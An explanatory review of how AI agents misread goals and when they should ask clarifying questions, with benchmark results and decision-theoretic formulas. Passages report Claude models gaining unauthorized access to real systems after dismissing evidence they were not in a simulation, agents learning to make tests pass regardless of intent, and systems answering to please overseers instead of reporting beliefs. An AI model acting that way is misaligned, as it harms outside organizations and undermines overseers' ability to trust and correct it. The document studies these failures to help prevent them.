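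The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the second stage never rewarded them.

They explain much of this with a simple model. A list of numbers $\phi$ describes the features of the training object, $w$ holds the value the agent currently gives each feature, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily the agent's network learns each feature. The agent values an object at $v = \phi\cdot Sw$. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target $1/\tau$, which changes the feature values to approximately

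$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\;S^\top\phi$$

In the simplest version, the agent learns all features equally readily and the target is 1. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross ends up valuing red at 0.5 and crosses at 0.5. If it then trains on a black cross, it already values the shape at 0.5, so training only has to add another 0.5. The agent splits this equally between the two features, ending with 0.25 for black and 0.75 for crosses, while red stays at 0.5. It now values a red cross at 1.25 and a black cross at 1, so it prefers the red cross to the black cross it has just been trained to reach.

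The full model, with values of $S$ fitted to the data, could predict the preferences of agents with two training stages after being fitted to agents with one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

This could be useful to developers who want to know what will remain from the first stage of training after a planned second stage. It predicts goals but doesn't prevent bad ones, and the evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze. Even the preference for shape may not carry over. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched only in colour, 89% of the time. For a coding agent, the list of features to include is also much less clear.

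### When models take a real system for a simulation

An agent can also misread its surroundings because it keeps believing something it was told about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

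The models' main error was about where they were, and there is no evidence that they had learned a different goal in training, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But the mistake resembles that of the agent that followed the anti-expert. In both cases, an assumption that had been reliable stopped being true, and the agent could have noticed this from what it observed. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had listed motivated reasoning among the problems behind incidents of this kind.

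Bayes' rule shows how much weight such evidence can deserve. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something that is 100 times as likely in a real system. It should raise its estimate of the probability that it is in a real system from 1% to about 50%. A second, independent observation of the same strength should raise the estimate to about 99%. If the agent instead dismisses each observation as part of a realistic simulation, its estimate stays at 1% however many it sees.

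In the repository, a configuration file might contain a comment that the database is only a test copy. If the agent then finds orders from hundreds of customers in the last few minutes, it should stop relying on the comment.

### Looking where the rival objectives disagree

The wall that the CoinRun agent could pass through is a good model for a test that the agent in the repository can apply to its own guess. The researchers had two explanations that fitted everything they had seen. They found a situation in which the explanations predicted different things, and looked at what happened there. The agent can do the same with its theories about what the team wants:

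1. It lists the objectives that fit what it has found so far, including at least one that would make its favourite a mistake.
2. It works out what else it would expect to find under each objective, and looks for a point on which they differ.
3. It writes these predictions down, checks that point, and only then commits to an objective.

Writing the predictions down first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Otherwise, an agent attached to its guess can reconcile almost any result with it.

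Suppose the agent's goal is to fix the failing test. The team may want the feature repaired, may have added the test for a feature nobody has built yet, or may be about to remove both the feature and its test.

| Observation | Repair it | Not built yet | About to be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test fails today | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The test passed last month | Expected | Not expected | Expected |
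| Meeting notes announce the removal | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

The agent can't tell which of the three objectives is correct by looking at the failure or running the test again. It can rule out the second by reading the test's history, and the meeting notes may show whether the third is correct. If it reads only the history, it will probably repair a feature that the team is about to delete.

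For the migration, the agent could look at recent code. If the team still wants to move to the new tables, developers will probably use them in new features. Suppose the agent would find such code with probability 0.8 if the team wants to finish the migration and 0.1 if the team has given up on it. With even priors, finding it raises the probability that the team wants to finish to 0.89. Successfully running the scripts on a copy of the database would leave that probability at 0.5, although an agent may be tempted to run this check because it feels like progress.

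The agent needs this test only when the objectives would lead to different actions. Shah and colleagues similarly propose that trained systems keep every goal that fits the training data and defer to people when those goals conflict. They point out that a system that acts only when all the goals agree may be too cautious. If it instead averages over the goals, its behaviour depends heavily on its prior.

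Developers can also apply the test to the agent itself. Suppose they suspect that it has learned to make tests pass, whether or not anyone wants the feature. They could give it a copy of the repository with a note explaining that one test should keep failing until the next release. An agent that reads the note and makes the test pass anyway has probably learned the wrong goal. If it leaves the test failing, the developers have some evidence that it handles this kind of case well, but they can't conclude that it would behave well in cases they haven't tried.

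### When the true objective is not on the list

The test can only distinguish between objectives the agent has thought of. Suppose the team has decided to keep old customers in the old tables permanently and put new customers in the new ones. The database would then look half-migrated by design. Recent code would use the new tables in this case too, so the agent's check would give the same result as if the task were to finish the migration. The agent would be 89% sure of the wrong objective, and running the remaining scripts would move customers the team meant to leave in the old tables.

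An agent can protect itself a little by adding "something else" to the list. If it gives this a prior of 0.2, splits the rest equally between "finish" and "give up", and assumes that "something else" would produce the observation half the time, the probability of "finish" rises to only 0.70 and "something else" ends up at 0.22. But these numbers are little more than guesses, and the agent can't predict anything from an unnamed objective, so it can't work out where to look for it.

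Surprise is a more useful warning. Suppose the agent finds a check, added last month, that keeps old customers out of the new tables. The check would be unlikely whether the team wanted to finish the migration or had given up on the new tables. If the agent gives it a probability of 0.02 under each objective, Bayes' rule leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, because it only compares the objectives with each other. The agent should notice that the check was unlikely under both, and look for a third objective that makes it likely. The robot in the lava example had no such warning during training.

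An agent's training can also affect which objectives it lists. An agent that has learned to make tests pass may never consider that someone wants a test to fail. Similarly, the models in the ARC-AGI-3 replays kept proposing games they already knew. A developer or a different model may be able to add the objectives the agent missed.

Agents with different goals may behave identically wherever their developers can check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a system that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't observe. It may learn to report what it believes, or to give answers that its developers would judge to be true. They prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that the system reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback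 is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the system is to learn the other goal, but it suggests that watching an agent's behaviour will not always reveal its goal.

Finally, two objectives may differ only in a situation that the agent can't safely test. If the last migration script deletes the old tables, running it would show whether anyone still needed them, but only after they were gone. If nothing in the files shows who uses those tables, the agent has to ask a person.

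## When to ask instead of guessing

A question takes up a person's attention, and the agent may have to wait for the reply. It should therefore ask only if it expects the answer to improve its choice by enough to justify the interruption. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information, an idea they developed in the 1960s. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) links it to Eric Horvitz's design principles for interactive software, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties when the benefit outweighs the burden. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a rule that a language model can apply before each question.

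### The rule, with the repository as an example

Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to objective $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the value of action $a$ if $\theta$ is what the team wants. An agent that acts now can expect

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

If it first asks question $q$ and hears answer $y$, its probabilities change to $b_y$ and it can choose again. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

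$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeds $c$, the burden of interrupting somebody, measured in the same units as $U$. Otherwise it acts on its best guess.

Suppose the agent in the repository thinks the team wants the test fixed with probability 0.6, the migration finished with probability 0.3, and nothing done with probability 0.1. Doing the right task scores 10 points, a wrong but reversible action loses 2, and doing nothing scores 0. Guessing "fix the test" scores $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2$ on average. If the agent asked and got a perfect answer, it would score 10 whenever there is a task and 0 when there is none, or 9 on average, so asking is worth the difference of 3.8 points.

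| Probabilities (test, migration, nothing) | Cost of a wrong action | Best guess yields | Perfect answer yields | Question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2 | 5.2 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 2 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 50 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50 | 0 (do nothing) | 9 | 9 |

If the agent loses 1 point for interrupting, it should ask in every case except the second. It is as sure of its guess in the third case as in the second, but a mistake in the third would lose far more points.

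A fixed confidence threshold can't capture this. If there is certainly a task, and the agent's best guess is right with probability $p$, a perfect answer is worth $(1-p)(R+L)$, where $R$ is the reward for the right task and $L$ the cost of a wrong action. (This assumes that guessing is better than doing nothing.) The agent should then ask whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{R+L}$$

With $R = 10$ and $c = 1$, the agent should ask below 92% confidence if the penalty for a mistake is 2, and below 98% if the penalty is 50. A fixed rule such as "ask if you are less than 95% sure" would make it ask too often in the first case and too rarely in the second.

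The most probable task isn't always the best guess either. Suppose the first two probabilities are swapped, so the team wants the migration with probability 0.6 and the test fix with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a wrong test fix scores −2 and a wrong migration −50. Running the migration would then score −14 on average, and fixing the test 1.6. An agent that can't ask should fix the test, although the team probably wants something else. If it can ask, the answer is worth 7.4.

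Dong and colleagues get the numbers for the rule from a language model, which lists the user's possible intentions with probabilities, then re-estimates those probabilities for each possible answer to a multiple-choice or yes-no question. They tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives for each condition and did not tune the rule.

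The exceptions came when the penalty for asking was high. In one guessing game, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65 when the penalty was 0.05 per question. When the penalty was 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high.

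The rule also works only when the agent is allowed to act on its best guess, which it isn't if a developer must approve the migration before it runs. For this reason, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which gives agents a budget for interruptions, counts confirmations required by policy separately from optional questions.

### Options between asking and guessing

Before asking, an agent can look for the answer in files, which is usually better than taking up a developer's attention. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) trains a research assistant with a reward that penalizes asking the user more than searching its memory. Suppose the agent in the repository loses 0.1 points for searching the team's chat and has an even chance of finding the answer. Asking at once yields $9 - 1 = 8$. Searching first, and asking only if the search fails,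 yields $9 - 0.1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 8.4$.

Some of what an agent needs to know is not in any file. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) distinguishes missing facts, such as an order number or a rule in a company's wiki, from open choices, such as which of two colours the customer wants. The agent can look up whether a test passed last month. But if the team hasn't decided whether to keep a feature, further searching won't help.

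Instead of asking, the agent can state an assumption and proceed. It can fix a failing test, for example, and write at the top of its report that it assumed the team still wants the feature. This suits work that somebody will read soon and can easily undo, but it does little good if the note ends up in a log that nobody opens. The agent can also cover several readings at once. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to choose between guessing, answering several plausible versions of a request, and asking. For the failing test, the agent could draft both a repair and a change that removes the feature, and let a developer pick one. Reading two drafts may take the developer longer than answering a question.

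While an agent waits for an answer, it can do the work that all the candidate tasks share. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that continue independent work while a question is pending. For instance, an agent comparing suppliers can extract their prices before it knows the missing requirement. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. *Nexus* (2026) describes software that also lets agents keep working while they wait, but holds any action that needs consent until it is approved. In the repository, the agent can find the commit that broke the test while it waits to hear whether anyone wants the test fixed.

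**Batching questions.** Suppose an interruption subtracts 1 point, and each question the developer has to read and answer subtracts another 0.2. A question worth 0.5 points doesn't justify its own message, but it does justify an extra line in a message the agent is already sending. Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount for every question, which they call a simplification, so their rule doesn't capture this benefit of batching. Batching works badly when one answer makes the other questions pointless. For example, if the team has abandoned the migration, nobody should have to answer three questions about its details.

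*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the choice between asking now and continuing as an optimal-stopping problem. Each further step may show whether the agent needs help, but it may also be irreversible. A warning is therefore useful only if it comes while recovery is still possible.

If the agent keeps working in the meantime, the answer also loses value. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound:

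$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing information. If half of its actions so far depend on a guess about the goal, an answer worth 3.8 at the start is now worth at most 1.9.

Gulati and colleagues tested how delay affects agents by removing information from task descriptions and supplying it at different points in the run. In one set of short tool-use tasks, agents that had the goal from the start succeeded 80% of the time in at least one of three attempts. The success rate was 78% when they learned the goal after a tenth of the expected actions, 50% after three tenths, and 40% when they never learned it. An agent that lacks the goal therefore does best to find it out in its first few actions.

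The pattern is less clear for other missing details. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs, such as which data source to use, stay useful until about halfway through a task. In the tool-use tasks, however, agents that got an answer at halfway succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that got none. Gulati and colleagues also warn in their abstract that an answer in the second half is worse than none. That was not true for code repair, where agents that learned the goal after nine tenths of the expected actions succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Some of these figures are based on only about 20 combinations of task and model.

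### When nobody can answer

At two in the morning, the agent can send a question but can't expect a reply before nine. In the first row of the table, guessing yields 5.2 points, while asking and waiting yields 8 minus the points lost to the delay. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 2.8 points. The loss may be greater if the team needs a working build at nine, and in that case the agent should fix the test and explain its assumption.

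Sometimes an agent can't get a reply. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about code, tells its agent in the prompt that it can't communicate with the user and must rely on its tools. Such an agent should still consider doing nothing. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −50, and the agent is only 60% sure of its best guess. Acting on that guess has an expected value of −14, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The agent should then leave the work undone and record the question where a developer may find it.

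Several agents may also need answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assumes one person who is only sometimes available, and a central controller that decides which questions to submit and which one the person answers next. If ten scheduled agents write to one developer overnight, each agent's question delays the answers to the other nine, and no agent can detect this delay by looking only at its own task.

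### How systems decide that they are unsure

The rule needs probabilities, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor source of them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to get around this. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
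2. The model gives each option a score.
3. KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least $1 - \hat q$.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The number $\hat q$ comes from a calibration set of about 400 situations in which the researchers know the right option. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right option. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, they set $\hat q$ so that about 85% of these values are no larger. For a new situation $x$ of the same kind, with right option $y$, the set of remaining options $C(x)$ then satisfies

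$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user accepts, here 0.15. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a larger $\hat q$, longer lists and more questions.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.75, so the agent keeps only options that score at least 0.25. If the test scores 0.6, the migration 0.3 and doing nothing 0.1, two options remain and the agent asks. If the scores are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, only the test remains and the agent goes ahead with it.

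KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than comparable methods. A robot arm sorting toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences completed 74% of tasks with KnowNo and 38% without help. But with KnowNo it asked for help in 92% of the trials, which took considerable human attention.

The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the calibration set and that the person answers correctly, and either assumption may fail in a repository. It holds only on average across situations, so an agent could meet its 85% target by handling hundreds of failing tests well and the occasional migration badly. KnowNo uses the same threshold for both, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

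#### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard, in which case a question to the user may not help, or because the request is vague. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report at every step both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, which ranges from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent asks the user for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5.

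Matsnev tested this with five models in simulated shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. He used the F1 score to measure whether agents asked about the right tasks. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of vague requests that led to a question. Keeping the two numbers separate, instead of using a single confidence score, raised F1 by about 0.28 on average across the models.

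That clearly improves on a weak baseline. The average F1 was 0.68 in the household tasks and 0.46 in the shopping tasks. An agent that asked about every request would have scored about 0.67, because half the requests were vague. The extra reporting may also have distracted the models. Average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two, and Matsnev found that some agents spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

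#### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch another agent do customer-service work and step in with a question when one would help. During training they know the customer's true goal $G^*$, written as a text of $L$ tokens (roughly, words). They reward question $Q$ and answer $A$ by how much the exchange makes that text easier to predict from the conversation $x$:

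$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

The model gets zero reward for asking nothing and a negative reward for a question that only adds distracting text, so it learns to ask only when it has a useful question. The simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise, the model could collect the reward by asking "can you tell me more?" every time.

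Across five agents, the trained model raised average task success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. The trained model's gain was modest partly because some of the agents were weak. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with them, and only 18% when given the full goal at the start, so its main problem was carrying out the task, which questions could not fix.

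Information gain, which active inverse reward design also uses to choose its questions, differs from the value of information. In the first row of the table, "Do you want the test fixed?" resolves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and is worth 3.6 points. "Do you want anything done tonight?" resolves about half as much, 0.47 bits, but is worth only 0.2 points, because the answer is much more likely to be "yes", and the agent would still fix the test after hearing it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the more general point that the best question need not be about whatever the agent is most unsure of.

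#### Counterfactual information gain

CIGAsk, by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trains a model to decide both when to ask and how. To reward how it asks, the method compares the real conversation with a counterfactual one from which the user's reply has been cut. If $y^*$ is the correct final answer, $h$ the conversation and $u$ the reply, the gain is

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

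If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The probabilities come from $P_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, F1 (here the overlap between its final answers and the correct ones) fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

A second reward trains the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly adds nothing, so the model can't gain this reward by never asking.

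In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax item, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

On a benchmark of such financial questions, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked on only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked on 76%, but its final answers were worse.

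Only about 16% of the requests in this benchmark are ambiguous, so at the 26% rate, roughly three in five of the method's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested the method only on answering questions, with a cooperative simulated user, and training it requires labels marking which requests are ambiguous. An agent that changes files would need a separate way to account for the damage a wrong guess can do.

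### What to ask

An agent that decides to ask needs a question that somebody can answer and whose answer would change what it does. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, collects candidate questions, then checks whether each is relevant to the request and still unresolved, and looks for those whose answers would change how the code behaves. With a limit of five questions, it chose better ones than three other methods did, across four coding agents.

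In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied which missing information affects an agent's success. They removed different kinds of information from real bug reports and feature requests, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 cases. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to predicting success. Error details, such as a message or a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash), contributed most, followed by guidance on how to implement the change. A description of the expected behaviour contributed less.

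The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues add that the information people most often leave out is not the most useful, but this is doubtful because their table and text conflict. In the table, error details are missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%. In the text, the two figures are swapped.

They also compared questions that users could answer with questions they couldn't. Answerable questions asked for something the user could see or do:

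| Answerable | Hard to answer |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

The researchers used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent:

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
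|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three successes in 250 tasks, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26.4% were about error details, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. They attribute the drop to useless exchanges that clutter the agent's context. That may explain part of it, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain all of it.

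An agent working in a repository can look up most details missing from a bug report, including the stack trace, so it should only ask about what the team alone can tell it. Its question should show what it already knows, as in "The export test has failed since Tuesday. Should I repair it, or are you removing the feature?" The developer can answer that in one word, whereas "What should I do?" leaves all the work to them.

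### Badly calibrated probabilities

An agent is well calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. An overconfident agent fails to ask questions just when they would be most useful. Suppose the agent in the repository is 95% sure that the team wants the test fixed, when the evidence supports only 60%. It estimates that asking is worth 0.5 points, when asking is really worth 3.8, so it doesn't ask.

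Agents tend to be overconfident about whether they will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps, and that reasoning models predicted their success no better than others. Both results concern known tasks, so agents could be better or worse calibrated about which task somebody wants.

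Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the model to look for bugs in the work instead of asking if the work was right. Training can also improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome, and the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in simulated household tasks. The agent learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. This method needs many completed tasks with known outcomes, which a team doesn't provide if it never comments on its agent's nightly work.

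### Costs that nobody has stated

Nobody tells the agent that the penalty for an interruption is 1 point, but it often doesn't need the exact figure. If the penalty is between 0.6 and 2 points, the agent should ask a question worth 3.8 points and skip one worth 0.5. The exact penalty matters only for questions worth between 0.6 and 2 points.

The agent may also be unsure how much harm a mistake would do. If it is 95% sure of its guess, and a wrong action is equally likely to do 2 or 50 units of harm, it should use the average of 26. Asking is then worth 1.7 units, which justifies an interruption that does 1 unit of harm. An agent that assumed the lower figure wouldn't ask.

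A principal can also describe in words how disruptive a question would be. *LHAW* (2026) tested prompts that described the user either as a supervisor available for questions or as a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The agent reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks with the supervisor and 56% with the executive, but it gained more from each question it asked the executive. It had become more selective, but it also skipped some questions that would have helped.

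Berant and colleagues told their assistant the numerical penalty for asking a question and for each word it wrote. It adapted sensibly even to penalties that were not used in training. A team could give similar guidance by adding a line to the scheduler entry, such as "message us only if the release is at risk".

### People who do not know the answer

The calculations so far assume that the person being asked knows the answer. If they know it with probability $k$, and "I don't know" tells the agent nothing about the task, the question is worth only $k$ times as much. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, a single clarifying question brought no usable answer in roughly two thirds of cases. At that rate, the question worth 3.8 would be worth about 1.3. Questions about location went unanswered most often, 75% to 87% of the time, because many users had no particular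 place in mind. These questions were sensible and on topic, and they made up about half of those one model asked.

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Suppose a developer's answer to "Do you want the test fixed?" is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she hasn't heard about last week's meeting. The question is then worth 1.4 points instead of 3.6. An agent that treats her answer as certain will also see no reason to check it before doing something more dangerous.

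*The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) tests agents with simulated users. Some give only part of the answer at first, others quote an outdated record or report two conflicting claims, and others can't get the information at all. All but the last group consult the current record when the agent asks again. A developer who says from memory that the team has cancelled the migration may also check the record if the agent asks where the team recorded the decision. If she doesn't know, the agent can ask who does.

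## Whether current agents ask at the right time

An agent can mistime its questions by guessing when it should ask or by asking when it could carry on. In the repository example, a perfect answer was worth 3.8 points and an interruption lost 1, so guessing there gives up 2.8 points, while a question that changes nothing loses 1. A useful test has to count both errors, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by always asking or never asking.

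In tests from 2026, agents guessed far too often instead of asking, although the newest models do much better than those from the spring. In records of real use, agents ask fairly often, but we can't tell from these records whether they ask at the right time.

### With the information, with questions, and with neither

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) adapts 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half in software engineering and half in querying databases, so that each has three to five "blockers". A blocker is a missing value, an ambiguous requirement or a contradiction that the agent can't resolve from its environment. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who answers if the question targets a blocker and otherwise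 replies "irrelevant question".

An agent discovers most blockers only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, but only 11% when it had the task description without access to the database. So an agent can ask about its overall goal at the start, but it can't ask all its questions then.

HiL-Bench uses an F1 score, as Matsnev did. Here recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker:

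$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores just 14.5%.

*LHAW*, the February 2026 benchmark that also varied how busy the user seemed, removes one or two pieces of information from long tasks. It tested agents on the resulting 285 tasks to see which gaps mattered. In 70 of them, agents could reliably work out what was missing, so asking would only have taken up the user's time.

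Both benchmarks report how many tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The first four rows of the table come from HiL-Bench and the rest from *LHAW*.

| Tasks | Model | Nothing missing | Gaps, may ask | Gaps, can't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, 3–5 blockers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | near 0 |
| Databases, 3–5 blockers | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | near 0 |
| Software, 3–5 blockers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | near 0 |
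| Software, 3–5 blockers | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | near 0 |
| Tool use, 1–2 details removed | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 78% | 47% |
| Tool use, 1–2 details removed | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 74% | 42% |
| Software, 1–2 details removed | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 91% | 69% |
| Software, 1–2 details removed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

The scores without questions differ so much because Trinh and colleagues excluded tasks that an agent could solve by guessing. GPT-5.2 could exceed its own full-information score because some of the original tasks appear in several shortened versions, so the two percentages cover slightly different mixes of tasks.

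The steep falls in HiL-Bench also follow partly from its scoring, since an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. Suppose an agent finds each of $n$ blockers independently with probability $r$. The chance that it finds all of them in at least one of three attempts is

$$1-(1-r^{n})^{3}$$

With four blockers and Opus 4.6's recall of 61% in the database tasks, this gives about 36%, close to the 39.3% the model actually scored. An agent with 90% recall, by the same calculation, would reach 96%. An agent that gets moderately better at noticing gaps can therefore solve many more tasks.

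### Asking too much and asking too little

The models tested in *LHAW* differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its tool-use runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50%. In the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A language model reviewed the runs that included questions and found unnecessary questions in 38% of those runs for GPT-5.2 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

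Asking questions still raised GPT-5.2's success in the tool-use tasks by 32 points, close to Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 31. But GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run, roughly 1.7 compared with 0.8 for Opus 4.5. A user who is happy to answer would hardly mind the extra questions, but a team that gets them every morning might.

Models can also adapt how much they ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 times per run when a gap was critical and the prompt described an attentive supervisor, compared with 0.22 times when the gap was harmless and the user was a busy executive.

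Whether agents ask also depends on the type of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of tool-use runs but only 11% of software runs. In HiL-Bench, no model found more than 36.2% of the blockers in the software tasks, although two found about 60% in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses. A model always has some idea of how to handle an error in code, even when it has no idea how one company defines an overcrowded school. The agent in the repository may therefore fail to ask about a migration because its guesses look normal to it.

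### The newest models on HiL-Bench

In the version of 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks 41 systems. These are some of them:

| Model | Score on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
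| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The score is most likely the percentage of tasks solved, because the margins of error are about what a percentage of 300 tasks would have. These margins are 4 to 6 points, so the top three models are practically tied. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 here, but its results in April averaged about 24% across the two kinds of task. Something about the test probably changed, so these scores are comparable only with others in this ranking.

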